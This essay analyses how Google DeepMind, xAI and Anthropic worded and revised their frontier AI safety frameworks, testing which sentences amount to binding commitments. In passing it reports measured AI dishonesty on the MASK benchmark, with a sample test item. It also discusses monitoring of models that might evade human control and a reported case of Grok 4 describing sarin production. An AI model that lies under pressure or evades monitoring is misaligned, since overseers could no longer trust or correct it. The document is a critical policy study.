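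This defence has some merit, because meeting a modest aim is better than breaking a firm promise. Mowshowitz doubted that OpenAI would keep its promise to test at every doubling, which by outside estimates could have meant as many as eight rounds of tests between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The same review criticised OpenAI for breaking a public promise to provide computing power for safety research.

Google DeepMind has also sometimes done more than its wording requires. In version 3.1 of its framework, the company says only that "we may engage relevant external actors" where appropriate, but its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing for all three kinds of misuse in the framework. This supports Shah's point that a developer can write cautiously and still test conscientiously, although it does not oblige the company to use outside testers for its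 next model.

If Google DeepMind hedged only out of care, one would expect it to keep the few explicit commitments it makes. Google signed the Seoul text, which uses the word "commit". *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the campaign group PauseAI, argues that the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro violated that text. PauseAI is not neutral, but if the charge is right, it weakens Shah's defence, because a company that rarely makes promises has less excuse for breaking them.

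One would also expect aims to become promises as the company gains experience, at least for easy acts. The comparison below shows that some did and others did not, so the missing "commit" is weak evidence either way. Caution about a young science is a good reason to write "aim" for an untried testing interval, but a poor reason to write it for telling a government about a dangerous model.

Stein-Perlman and Shah also disagree less than they first appear to. Stein-Perlman wanted companies to make firm commitments and also describe their expectations, clearly distinguishing the two. A company that chooses its commitments carefully should find that easy. If the leadership did weigh which acts to promise, readers should assume that it chose "aim" deliberately and not as a loose way of writing "will".

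### Seven subjects in four versions

| Subject | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | "aiming to evaluate our models every 6x in effective compute" | "intend to evaluate" the most powerful models "regularly" | "conduct a risk assessment for the first external deployment" | An assessment "prior to the first external deployment", except for some low-risk releases |
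| Halting work | "would put on hold" work, or add other protocols | A response plan "may involve" a hold | No sentence on halting | No sentence on halting |
| Safety case after release | No sentence on updating it | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" | "may be updated" |
| Telling governments | "exploring internal policies" on alerting outside bodies | "aim to share information" | "aim to share relevant information" | Same as 3.0 |
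| Security at the biological and cyber thresholds | None assigned | Level 2, recommended | Level 2, recommended | Level 2+, recommended |
| Models that might evade human control | Left to future work | Monitoring "may be applied" | Monitoring "may be applied", in a section that is "illustrative only" | "we will carry out periodic residual risk assessments" |
| Revising the framework | "will be reviewed periodically" | "will publish substantive revisions as appropriate" | "will be updated at least once a year" | "will be reviewed at least once a year" |

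The testing row shows how the verb alone can mislead. Suppose the company trains a model with ten times the effective compute of the last one it tested, and runs no tests during training. Under version 1.0, it has missed its stated interval and should explain why. Under version 2.0, nobody could show a breach, because "intend" only describes a plan and "regularly" doesn't specify an interval. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 use the firmer "conduct", but they tie the main assessment to release and set no fixed interval for testing a model that is still in development.

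Google DeepMind weakened its sentence on halting and then removed it. In version 1.0, if a model reached the evaluation thresholds before its safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" deployment or development, "or implement additional protocols" such as more precise tests. The "or" would have let the company keep working if the extra protocols ensured that no model crossed a threshold unprotected, so Mowshowitz was too generous in reading the sentence as a promise to halt. In version 2.0, the response plan "may involve" a hold. Version 3.0 dropped the sentence and listed the conditions under which the company considers a risk acceptable. From version 2.0 onward, the firm rule is that releases "take place only after" an internal review.

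### The safety case after release

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a model is safe enough to release. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind wrote that after release the safety case "will be updated" using red-teaming (having people attack a system to find its weaknesses) and new analysis of likely threats. In version 3.0, it wrote that safety cases and safeguards "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring".

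Suppose the company releases a model in January with a safety case that relies on a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents. In June, outside researchers publish a way to bypass the filter, and the company does not update the safety case.

Version 2.0 requires the company to update the safety case. The requirement has no deadline, but the company would have broken it if it withdrew the model two years later without having changed the January text. An outsider would need dated copies of the safety case to establish that.

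Under version 3.0, the same conduct breaks no commitment. Even if the company's staff decide that an update is necessary, "may" only permits them to make one. The phrase "deemed necessary by post-market monitoring" also doesn't specify who decides, since somebody has to judge the results of the monitoring. The next sentence uses "will" instead, and material updates "will be submitted to the appropriate governance function for review". The switch from "may" to "will" counts against the charitable reading that the company will update the safety case whenever it needs updating.

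The second sentence adds a duty to submit updates to the safety case for review. If the company rewrote the safety case to rely on a different filter and never sent the new argument for review, it would be in breach. But the duty arises only when the company chooses to update the safety case, so a company that leaves its January text unchanged for two years has nothing to submit.

There is a reasonable case for changing the old wording, because "will be updated", read literally, requires a revision even when nothing has changed. That wastes effort on a model that the company replaces after three months. But the company could have fixed this by keeping "will" and changing the condition, for example by writing that it will update the safety case whenever new evidence undermines it.

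Other parts of version 3.0 fill only some of the gap. The company reassesses later versions of a model if they have meaningful new capabilities. That would catch a model that had become more dangerous, but in the nerve agent example the model is the same and the attackers have improved. Version 2.0 covered this situation in a second sentence, which version 3.0 omits. Under that sentence, safeguards "should be reviewed periodically" in light of misuse incidents, among other things.

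Version 3.1 drops "if deemed necessary" and adds that monitoring includes information about incidents. Neither edit requires Google DeepMind to update the safety case, since removing the condition only broadens its permission to do so.

### Telling governments about a dangerous model

"We aim to" has almost disappeared from the framework. In versions 3.0 and 3.1 it occurs once, in a commitment to "aim to share relevant information" with governments where doing so would help make frontier AI safer. This applies if Google DeepMind assesses that a model has reached a critical capability level and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety".

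This is firmer than version 1.0, in which the company was only "exploring" policies on alerting outside bodies, but the trigger has become narrower. The example in version 1.0 was a model that meets the evaluation thresholds, which are meant to give early warning. Since version 2.0, the model must have reached the critical level itself, and the company must also judge that the danger is material and unmitigated.

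Suppose the company's own assessment finds in March that a model has crossed the cyber threshold, that its safeguards do not hold and that the public is at risk. By June, the company has not told any government. If "aim to" means best efforts, the company would need a good reason for the delay, especially since contacting an official is easy. It would breach the commitment if it kept quiet to protect a product launch, but probably not if it spent a few weeks working out how to pass on details of the flaw without leaking them.

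In many other cases, Google DeepMind could stay silent without breaching its framework. It might not have finished its assessment, or it might have concluded that its safeguards were good enough or that telling a government would not make frontier AI safer. It also does not have to give a warning about a model that has only reached an alert threshold, however quickly that model is improving.

An outsider would see the same silence in all of these cases, and also if the company had no dangerous model. Checking whether the company had followed the sentence would require both its internal assessment and knowledge of what it had told officials. If the company does contact officials, it also decides what to tell them, because the framework only lists what the information "may include". The company "may also consider disclosing information" to parties other than governments, which permits it to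 consider disclosure but doesn't require it to.

Some hedging here is defensible, since a leaked description of an unfixed weakness could help attackers. This justifies controlling what Google DeepMind shares and how, but it hardly explains why the company does not say it will tell a government that such a risk exists.

### Where the wording became firmer

Version 2.0 addressed part of Stein-Perlman's strongest objection. It recommended a security level for each misuse threshold and set out a process for deployment safeguards that "will be applied to models reaching a CCL" (critical capability level). It also required an internal body to find the safety case adequate before a general release. Version 3.0 extended that requirement to all external deployments, and to large internal deployments of models that can speed up AI research. A large internal deployment of such a model without the review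 would now breach the framework, but outsiders would struggle to detect it.

Under version 3.0's rules on acceptable risk, a model that had reached a misuse threshold was acceptable "if, for example", its safeguards and security met certain conditions. "For example" implied that a model could qualify in other ways. Version 3.1 deletes "for example", so a model has to meet the listed conditions.

Version 3.1 also added earlier warning thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for harm that would be "significant but not severe". One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under version 3.0, the company would have deemed a model acceptable if it fell just short of the critical level for these weapons. Under version 3.1, if such a model has reached the tracked level, the company may release it externally only after an internal review finds the remaining risk acceptable.

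The other tracked level covers models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that they might undermine human control. Version 3.0 covered this in the section it called "illustrative only", which listed monitoring that "may be applied" as one possible response. Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind "will carry out periodic residual risk assessments" of any model that reaches the level. If an assessment finds that the risk from internal use is unacceptable without further safeguards, "these will be applied". Google DeepMind would therefore breach the framework if it skipped the assessments or ignored such a finding. However, version 3.1 omits a higher level, described in versions 2.0 and 3.0, for models whose dangerous reasoning escapes monitoring.

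For the weapons, cyber and manipulation thresholds, version 3.1 raises the recommended protection of model weights from Level 2 to "Security Level 2+", but does not require it. Level 2 comes from a scale by the research organisation RAND, and the plus adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Google DeepMind uses the verb "recommend" for the new level and says the additional measures "may include" background checks and dedicated insider risk teams, although the newsletter review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that the company "commits to a higher security standard for misuse risks". Under the rules on acceptable risk, the company can also use weaker security if it judges it adequate, for instance because it matches what others apply to similar models. Google DeepMind could therefore leave a model at Level 2 after it crossed the cyber threshold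 without violating the framework.

### Reasons given for the changes

Version 3.0 gives no reason for changing the safety-case sentence. It lists the dates of earlier versions but not what changed between them. The company's announcement, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Google DeepMind*, describes part of the update as "refining our risk assessment process". That phrase might cover the change from "will" to "may", but it does not explain it. The company had agreed in Seoul to explain publicly any change of approach.

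SaferAI's study also looked at how companies had revised their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues concluded that some commitments appear to have weakened over time "without clear justification", and that outsiders cannot easily tell a weakening from a legitimate adaptation without change logs. The safety-case sentence illustrates this problem.

Version 3.1 has a change log that lists six changes, three of which Rijo calls editorial. According to the log, the new security level is meant to protect against non-state actors and insiders.

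All six entries describe additions or improvements, and the log omits at least two changes in the other direction. In version 3.0, the framework "will be updated at least once a year", so anyone could have pointed to a breach if a year had passed with no new version. Version 3.1 replaces "updated" with "reviewed". An annual review is arguably more sensible than a compulsory update, but the review is internal, and the framework does not commit the company to publishing the result.

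The log also omits a new way to respond to a warning. Under version 3.0, if a model set off an alert but was still far from the critical level, the response plan could add further tests. Under version 3.1, if the company also considers the risks acceptable, the plan "may include updating the alert threshold". This can be reasonable when an alert goes off too early, but it also lets the company move the threshold after a model has crossed it, and the framework does not require the company to announce the change.

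## xAI's change from "would" to "may" in 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, changed the verb in a list of emergency measures, whereas Google DeepMind's switch from "will" to "may" affected one sentence. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 described what the company "would" do if it learned of an imminent threat (xAI, 2025), and the finished version of 20 August described what it "may" do (xAI, 2025). The August version also sets a numerical limit on how dishonest a model can be at release, and a week later xAI announced a model that exceeded it.

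xAI later revised the framework twice. It kept the passages discussed here in the December 2025 version (xAI, 2025) but rewrote much of the framework in June 2026 (xAI, 2026). The company took the name SpaceXAI the following month, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

| Subject | February 2025 (draft) | August and December 2025 | June 2026 |
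|---|---|---|---|
| Outside red teams | "will subject Grok to" attacks by "internal and qualified external red teams" | No sentence on outside attacks | Evaluations "may include" red-teaming |
| Acting on an imminent threat | "would take steps" | "may take steps" | "will investigate" and, "if necessary, take action" |
| Telling law enforcement | "would immediately notify" | "may notify", "if we determine it is warranted" | "will provide" authorities with the incident reports that the law requires |
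| Shutting a system down | "would temporarily fully shut down" | "may temporarily fully shut down" | "may temporarily fully shut down" |
| Reviewing the event afterwards | "would perform a post-mortem" | "may perform a post-mortem" | "may perform a post-mortem" |
| Dishonesty limit for release | An example, "e.g. <50%" | "less than 1 out of 2" | None |

### What xAI had to do before and after

Taken at face value, the draft required xAI to have outsiders attack Grok's safeguards. It set no date or frequency, but xAI would have broken the requirement if it had withdrawn a model without ever letting an outside team attack it. The August version drops the requirement and mentions outside red teams only as possible readers, to whom xAI "may" give unredacted copies of what it publishes. The draft had a similar permission alongside the requirement. The August version also cites independent assessments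 of the models' hacking ability, but these measure what a model can do rather than how well its safeguards resist attack.

In the sentence on notifying law enforcement, the August version drops "immediately" and changes "would" to "may". Suppose xAI learns on Monday that someone is using Grok to prepare an attack on a power grid, and calls the police on Friday. That delay would breach the February wording. The August wording lets xAI judge whether a call is warranted ("if we determine it is warranted"), and because it says "may", xAI could decide that a call is warranted and still not make one.

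The August version of the shutdown sentence also gives xAI discretion at two points. In both versions, the sentence applies only if xAI determines that leaving a system running would "materially and unjustifiably" raise the likelihood of a catastrophe. Under the February version, xAI would then shut the system down. Under the August version, it can make that determination and still leave the system running. The word "unjustifiably" already allowed xAI to weigh the chance of a false alarm or the harm to customers who depend on the system, which a company might reasonably want to consider.

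Outsiders would rarely see these decisions, so the change matters most inside the company. xAI lets employees anonymously report departures from the framework and protects them from retaliation. An employee who saw managers decide against a shutdown could have reported it as a departure under the February wording, but "may" allows that decision. xAI separately protects staff who warn government agencies about imminent threats.

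SaferAI's study, by Stelling and colleagues, compared the two versions and lowered xAI's scores for outside verification of safeguards, outside replication of tests and the use of external auditors because xAI dropped its red-team commitment. The study also links the broader move to "may", including in the sentence on law enforcement, to lower scores for escalation procedures, sharing information with outside bodies and, again, outside verification and auditors. It does not give the earlier scores, so the size of each drop is unknown. xAI still scores 50% for escalation, the same as Anthropic and G42, because it at least lists concrete steps.

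The study slightly overstates how firm the February draft was. It reports that xAI had committed to notify law enforcement "immediately", but the draft lists this under "including potentially the following steps". xAI clearly said only that it would take some steps to stop the event, and in August it weakened that to "may take steps".

### "Would" in a document labelled a draft

xAI arguably promised nothing in February, so it had nothing to weaken. On this reading, "would" meant "would, if we adopted this". Every page was marked "DRAFT", and xAI wrote that it expected the framework "to apply to future models not currently in development", so even the application of the whole document was worded as a forecast. xAI also used "intend to" twelve times, even for basic steps such as testing models before public release.

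The draft's limit to future models excluded Grok 4 and Grok Code Fast 1, which were already in development when it came out. In a training data disclosure attached to its December 2025 framework, xAI dates the start of training for both to about September 2024. Of the models listed there, only Grok 4.1 began training after the draft, in about May 2025, and the draft may never have governed any release.

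Writers can also use "would" simply because an event is unlikely. Someone who tells a neighbour "if your house caught fire, I would call the fire brigade" has given an assurance, and the neighbour could fairly complain if no call came.

The August text helps to choose between these readings. If "would" only marked the draft as provisional, we would expect xAI to have changed it to "will" or the present tense in the final version. xAI did that elsewhere. In the draft, Grok "would apply heightened safeguards" to requests for help with mass violence, and in August xAI's models "apply heightened safeguards" to them. For the emergency steps, xAI changed "would" to "may" instead. So xAI perhaps did not withdraw a promise, but it drafted one and then chose not to make it.

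The argument from "would" doesn't apply to the red-team sentence, which used "will" in the draft. xAI did not explain any of the changes in the August version, which has no change log.

The draft also included a plan to replace it "within three months". Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, treated this as a deadline of 10 May and announced that xAI had missed it. Missing a planned date is not strictly breaking a promise, but xAI took six months instead of three and had no finished framework during that time.

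### A limit with a number

xAI made the verbs more permissive but made one threshold definite. The draft had a table of benchmarks with placeholder thresholds, such as "<X% lying on MASK (e.g. <50%)". In August, xAI replaced this placeholder with a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2, which it called its "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment".

MASK tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The tester asks a question in a setting that rewards a lie, then asks it again neutrally to find out what the model believes. In one item, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

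xAI published the result for Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming, in a model card dated 26 August, six days after the framework. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) gives a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, almost 22 points above the limit. xAI suggested that its safety training might be part of the cause, since it teaches the model to answer anything that does not show clear intent to do something prohibited.

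The card does not mention the limit, so xAI never wrote that it did not apply. xAI wrote that the results "do not currently pose serious concerns" because the model was "intended for agentic coding applications", in which it edits files and runs programs itself, and was not expected to be widely used as a general-purpose assistant.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who had criticised Google DeepMind's first framework, replied in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that the limit applies "full stop, not conditional on capabilities or use case". The framework's wording supports him, since it covers "system deployment" and makes no exception for coding models. xAI also weakens its own reason in the model card, where it justifies running nearly the same tests as for Grok 4 on the grounds that the model "can be used as a general-purpose chat model". Stein-Perlman also wondered what analysis of losing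 control of an AI would leave out coding agents. They act on computers with less supervision than chatbots, so they seem to need the limit more than chatbots do.

xAI had better defences in its own text. It introduces its thresholds as ones it "may utilize", and MASK as an example of a benchmark it "may use". It also allows that, for a particular "type of release", the benefits may outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. A lawyer could build an exception for coding models out of that last sentence. But xAI did not argue in the card that the benefits outweighed the risk, and a general "may" at the start of a document is a weak reason to ignore a specific limit later in it. When it revised the framework in December, xAI could have confined the limit to general-purpose assistants. It repeated the sentence word for word.

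The release was a breach on any ordinary reading. The numerical limit did not prevent it, but anyone with the two documents could find the breach by comparing 71.9 with 50. An outsider could not check the emergency steps this way. They would need to know what xAI had learned, what it had decided and whether it had contacted anyone, and they would still find no breach, because the framework says only that xAI "may" take those steps.

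### What the number measured

A model could visibly breach the threshold without being dangerous. Stein-Perlman thinks MASK provides almost no evidence about catastrophic misalignment, because a model with hidden goals would try to look honest in tests, and because lying on request is different from pursuing its own goals. Passing is also easier than "less than 1 out of 2" implies. Evasive answers do not count as lies, so a model can pass while answering honestly less than half the time. Grok 2 lied on 63% of the questions and answered honestly on 14%.

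Grok Code Fast 1 failed to meet the limit, but other models could pass narrowly. Microsoft's catalogue page for a later model, *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, lists a dishonesty rate of 0.47. By April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) was reporting results from "a modified version" of MASK, while the framework's limit still referred to MASK without qualification. When a company changes the test but keeps the same numerical limit, readers need to know how the two tests compare.

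xAI's other numerical limit, the one on restricted biology and chemistry questions, shows what happens when the result is missing. Stein-Perlman noted that xAI did not report whether its models stayed below 1 in 20, or whether the limit applied when users tried to get round the safeguards. The Grok Code Fast 1 card gives an answer rate of zero on harmful requests, but for a different and broader set covering crimes from hacking to child abuse. In late August, Stein-Perlman found that Grok 4 would still describe how to make the nerve agent sarin. That is alarming, but one answer cannot establish a rate, and only xAI can run its internal benchmark.

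### Grok 4 without a model card

The MASK breach was visible only because xAI published the score. A month earlier, it had released Grok 4, its flagship model, with no model card (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but did not give the results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at the rival company Anthropic, called the omission "reckless" and asked which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly, which nobody outside the company could determine.

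SaferAI's study treats this as a failure to keep a commitment to share evaluation results. The February draft is poor evidence for that charge. It lists sharing benchmark results "upon new major releases" among things that "we may publish", and Grok 4 was already in development when xAI limited the draft to later models. The Seoul agreement supports the charge better. According to Nolan, it included a commitment to disclose models' capabilities and be open about risk assessments. xAI did publish a Grok 4 model card alongside the new framework on 20 August, but by then the public had been using the model for more than a month.

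The August framework kept benchmark results in the list of things xAI "may publish". If xAI had withheld the Grok Code Fast 1 score, it would still have breached the numerical limit, but it would not have broken a promise to publish. Such a limit needs to be paired with a firm duty to publish the result, which xAI did not have.

### The limit disappears

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no procedure linked a breach to a release decision. The institute had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before xAI's newest framework took effect at the end of the month.

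The new text partly addresses this criticism. xAI "will only proceed" with developing or releasing a model if its risks "are determined to be acceptable". This commitment is firmer than anything on stopping in the earlier versions. xAI also makes evaluations a precondition for public release and promises a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year.

But xAI has removed both numerical limits. It refers to risk tiers and thresholds without giving their values, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". Under this wording, xAI could release another coding model with a 71.9% dishonesty rate on MASK, explain that it expects few people to use it as a general assistant, and determine that the risk is acceptable. That reasoning contradicted the framework in August 2025, but since June 2026 it could count as compliance.

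## Anthropic's move from conditional promises to plans and public goals

xAI loosened its verbs without explaining why. Anthropic announced that it was giving up a promise and gave its reasons. From 2023 to 2025, it had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with plans for itself, recommendations for the whole industry and a list of public goals. Its firmest wording now covers reporting.

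The first version of the policy dates from September 2023 and the second from October 2024. Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. The rewrite, version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026 and had been revised four times by July. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

### The promise of 2023

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risks "below acceptable levels". This wording commits Anthropic to a result, subject to a condition. The commitment needs no deadline because it forbids an act, and Anthropic would break it by training a single such model without the safeguards.

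The promise was weak because Anthropic itself judged what was "acceptable". Between 2023 and 2025 it kept the promise but changed what it had to do to meet it, as shown in the change log in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In version 2.0 it replaced tests specified in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from the danger thresholds. In version 2.1 it dropped a commitment to have tests for the next safety level ready by the time it built models at the current one.

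Version 2.2 narrowed the set of attackers that Anthropic must guard against under its ASL-3 security standard (ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's name for its numbered sets of safeguards). Before May 2025, the standard explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. If any other skilled employee had stolen a model, critics could have argued that Anthropic's security fell short of the standard. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, so critics could no longer make that argument from the same theft.

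Some of Anthropic's reasons for these changes are good. For example, tests fixed in advance can miss new dangers. But a reader who compared only the central promise in each version would have seen no change, as with Microsoft's promise to pause.

### Three days late

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed version 1.0 and published the result. Anthropic (2026) still had the review on its policy page in May 2026. It lists four shortfalls:

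- Anthropic finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It changed the tasks in its tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage arguably required.
- Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as taking the best of several answers.
- Tests in one domain were not designed to establish the safety margin in the policy, which allowed for sixfold further scaling.

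Anthropic judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk, and it is hard to disagree about the three-day delay. The delay counts as a breach only because version 1.0 set an interval. Google DeepMind was "aiming" to test after every three months of fine-tuning at the time, so it could have run three days late without breaking a commitment. If critics treat every small admission as a scandal, companies will learn to write "aim" instead of committing to fixed intervals.

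Anthropic dealt with three of the four shortfalls by changing the policy. It extended the interval to six months, removed the ambiguity about the tasks, and replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates. For the fourth, the missing techniques, it described only a change in practice, which was to track such gaps systematically. It drew two lessons, that "we needed to incorporate more flexibility into our policies" and that it needed to track its compliance better.

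The argument for the longer interval is that the shorter one had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. That is a real problem, although a two-week grace period would also have covered a three-day delay. The margin is a clearer case for flexibility, because Anthropic says its techniques could not give the confident predictions that its promise required.

### Plans for one company, recommendations for all

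Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says the company dropped its old promise because of a collective action problem. The earlier policy required Anthropic to reduce its own risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Anthropic argues that if it paused to build safeguards while rivals went ahead without them, the least careful developers would set the pace, and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

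The new policy therefore has a table with separate columns for what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry ought to do. The industry recommendations use "should". At each threshold, "a frontier developer should make a strong argument" that its models will not lead to a particular kind of catastrophe. Anthropic is a frontier developer, but it writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

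The company's own column mixes "will" with "expect". The table below gives both for version 3.4.

| Capability threshold | What Anthropic "will" do | What it "expects" |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its current protections | To meet the industry recommendation continuously |
| Replacing scarce experts in making novel ones | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and share threat pathways with policymakers | Nothing stated |
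| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Describe capabilities, monitoring and risk in its reports | To be able to meet the recommendation continually |
| Automating AI research | Run ambitious security projects, log critical development work, assess alignment, improve its attacks on its own safeguards, publish reports | "Broadly" to lead the industry in reducing risk |

For known weapons, Anthropic combines a promise with a forecast. It promises filters on dangerous requests "at least as robust as" the first ones it built, so removing them or weakening them below that standard would be a breach. It only expects the filters to keep stopping attackers who adapt, and says it cannot guarantee this. This uncertainty resembles that of the satellite launch in the UNIDROIT comments, where nobody can be sure of the result.

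Anthropic does not even forecast that it will meet its own recommendations at the thresholds for novel weapons and automated research. Those recommendations would probably require security at about Level 4 on the RAND scale. The omission is easy to miss because both rows contain "will", which makes them look at least as firm as the others.

It is also unclear how firm those "will" sentences are. Their column is headed "our plan as a company", and the introduction describes such plans as things "which we expect to achieve" whatever other companies do. On that description, "will" states a plan or a forecast. But a footnote says the column summarises "commitments" drawn from elsewhere in the policy and from related documents. To find out what a sentence in the table obliges Anthropic to do, a reader has to trace it to its source, which for several sentences is the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

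### Goals with dates

The roadmap is a public list of safety projects. Anthropic writes in the policy that the roadmap's goals "are not hard commitments but rather public goals", so missing one breaks no promise. Anthropic does promise to maintain a roadmap, publish it with redactions, and report whether it achieves the goals, so concealing a missed goal would be a breach.

Some goals are easier to check than most commitments in safety frameworks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves one such goal from February 2026, with a target date of 1 January 2027: Anthropic "will establish" an internal method of finding jailbreaks in its filters for chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match or beat all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. A report would compare the two sets of findings, and Anthropic stated "moderate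 confidence" that it would meet the goal.

Anthropic completed the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounties Anthropic had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September. By April, it had completed two other goals, launching its unconventional security research projects and writing an internal report on data retention.

A dated goal with a stated chance of success can tell the public more than "we will apply appropriate safeguards". But it still matters whether the goal or the promise sets the standard. Anthropic's policy says the company will improve its attacks on "our deployment safeguards" until they beat the bounty participants, and it does not limit this work to chemical and biological weapons. The completed goal is narrower. If the table only summarises the roadmap, Anthropic has finished that item, but a reader who took "will"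 literally would expect it to go on to other safeguards.

Anthropic can also change its goals, but it "will strive to avoid" making them less ambitious merely because it cannot achieve them. Anthropic is committing only to an attempt, but the wording still constrains it somewhat. If the automated system had lagged behind the bounty participants in November and Anthropic had lowered the target to the level of the average participant, it would have needed a reason other than its own failure. Outsiders could have noticed the change because Anthropic archives the original wording of goals that it completes or substantially modifies.

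By October 2026, the roadmap also included a public goal on the speed of research. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic plans a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027.

### Promises to delay, and the freedom to pause

Some promises to delay remain in an appendix to the policy, but they depend on what competitors are doing. Anthropic "will delay" development and deployment as needed in two scenarios. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor is close. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make the same kind of argument, and Anthropic must match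 their safeguards.

If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic "will make a significant effort" to catch up but "will not necessarily delay". The second phrase is useful because it makes clear in advance that Anthropic has no duty to delay.

"Will delay" is as firm as the verb in the 2023 promise, but the commitment now depends on what Anthropic knows about its rivals. Under the 2023 promise, Anthropic could not proceed without adequate safeguards, however little it knew about them. Now it has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, and it may go ahead when the evidence is unclear. It concedes that "in many cases, we will not have enough information" to tell whether a scenario applies.

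After readers pointed to unclear language in version 3.0, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause development whenever it considers this appropriate, even if the policy does not require a pause. Anthropic writes in the policy itself that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover.

Neither sentence requires Anthropic to pause, since it could strongly consider pausing, decide to continue, and still have done what it said it would. The clarification does rule out reading the appendix as a complete list of the situations in which Anthropic would stop. It could also help an employee who wants a pause and whose manager says the policy doesn't provide for one.

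Anthropic has since paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause was in place on 30 November 2026, but the clarification would not prevent Anthropic from resuming releases the next week with the same safeguards.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. But he also sets a more general condition, writing that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that it could build AI safely, "we would stop". The verb is firm enough, but the statement appears in an essay and depends on a change in the company's beliefs.

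### "Will" in front of a weaker verb

Much of version 3.4 concerns Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models and explains its decisions to continue. The promises about these reports are mostly firm. Anthropic "will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months", which readers can check against the publication dates. It published reports in February and August 2026, and the next is due by February 2027.

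In other sentences, Anthropic follows "will" with a verb of effort and so says only that it will try. It "will strive to advance" its industry recommendations and "will aim to minimize redactions" in its public reports.

The passage on redactions shows how much the verb after "will" matters. Anthropic "will disclose the existence of each redaction" and will "aim to give a brief justification". If it published a report with 300 redactions, disclosed 299 of them and explained none, the undisclosed one would be a clear breach. The missing explanations would be a breach only if Anthropic had made no reasonable effort to provide them, and the number of redactions would be a breach only if it had not really tried to limit it. The promise to disclose each redaction is new in version 3.4 and is one of the few places where the 2026 revisions made a duty firmer.

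Another sentence gives Anthropic two ways to comply. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, the company will keep its practices in line with the description "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in later reports. Suppose Anthropic reports in August that two people must approve any access to a model's weights, then in September starts requiring only one. Under the first option alone, this would be a breach, but the second lets Anthropic comply by disclosing the change in its next report, perhaps as late as February. Anthropic would then be in breach only if it failed to report a noteworthy change, and outsiders would learn of that only through a leak or an audit.

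The alternative has a decent reason behind it, since a company that can never change a safeguard it has described will describe fewer of them. Anthropic adds that it "should make a strong attempt" to keep lasting changes from significantly raising the risk. The phrase combines a recommendation ("should") with a reference to effort ("attempt"), where a reader would most want a promise.

The governance duties are firmer. Anthropic will share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, brief its oversight trust regularly, and report to its board every quarter on possible breaches of the policy. It will not use non-disparagement agreements to discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. It will also hire an outside firm about once a year to review whether it followed the main procedures. That review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer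 could find that a report came out late but is not asked whether the safeguards it describes worked.

Public disclosure is less certain. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it "will promptly notify the Board" but only "may provide public notice". It also does not promise to publish the annual review. Публic disclosure of a lapse like the three-day delay, or of a much more serious one, would therefore be optional today.

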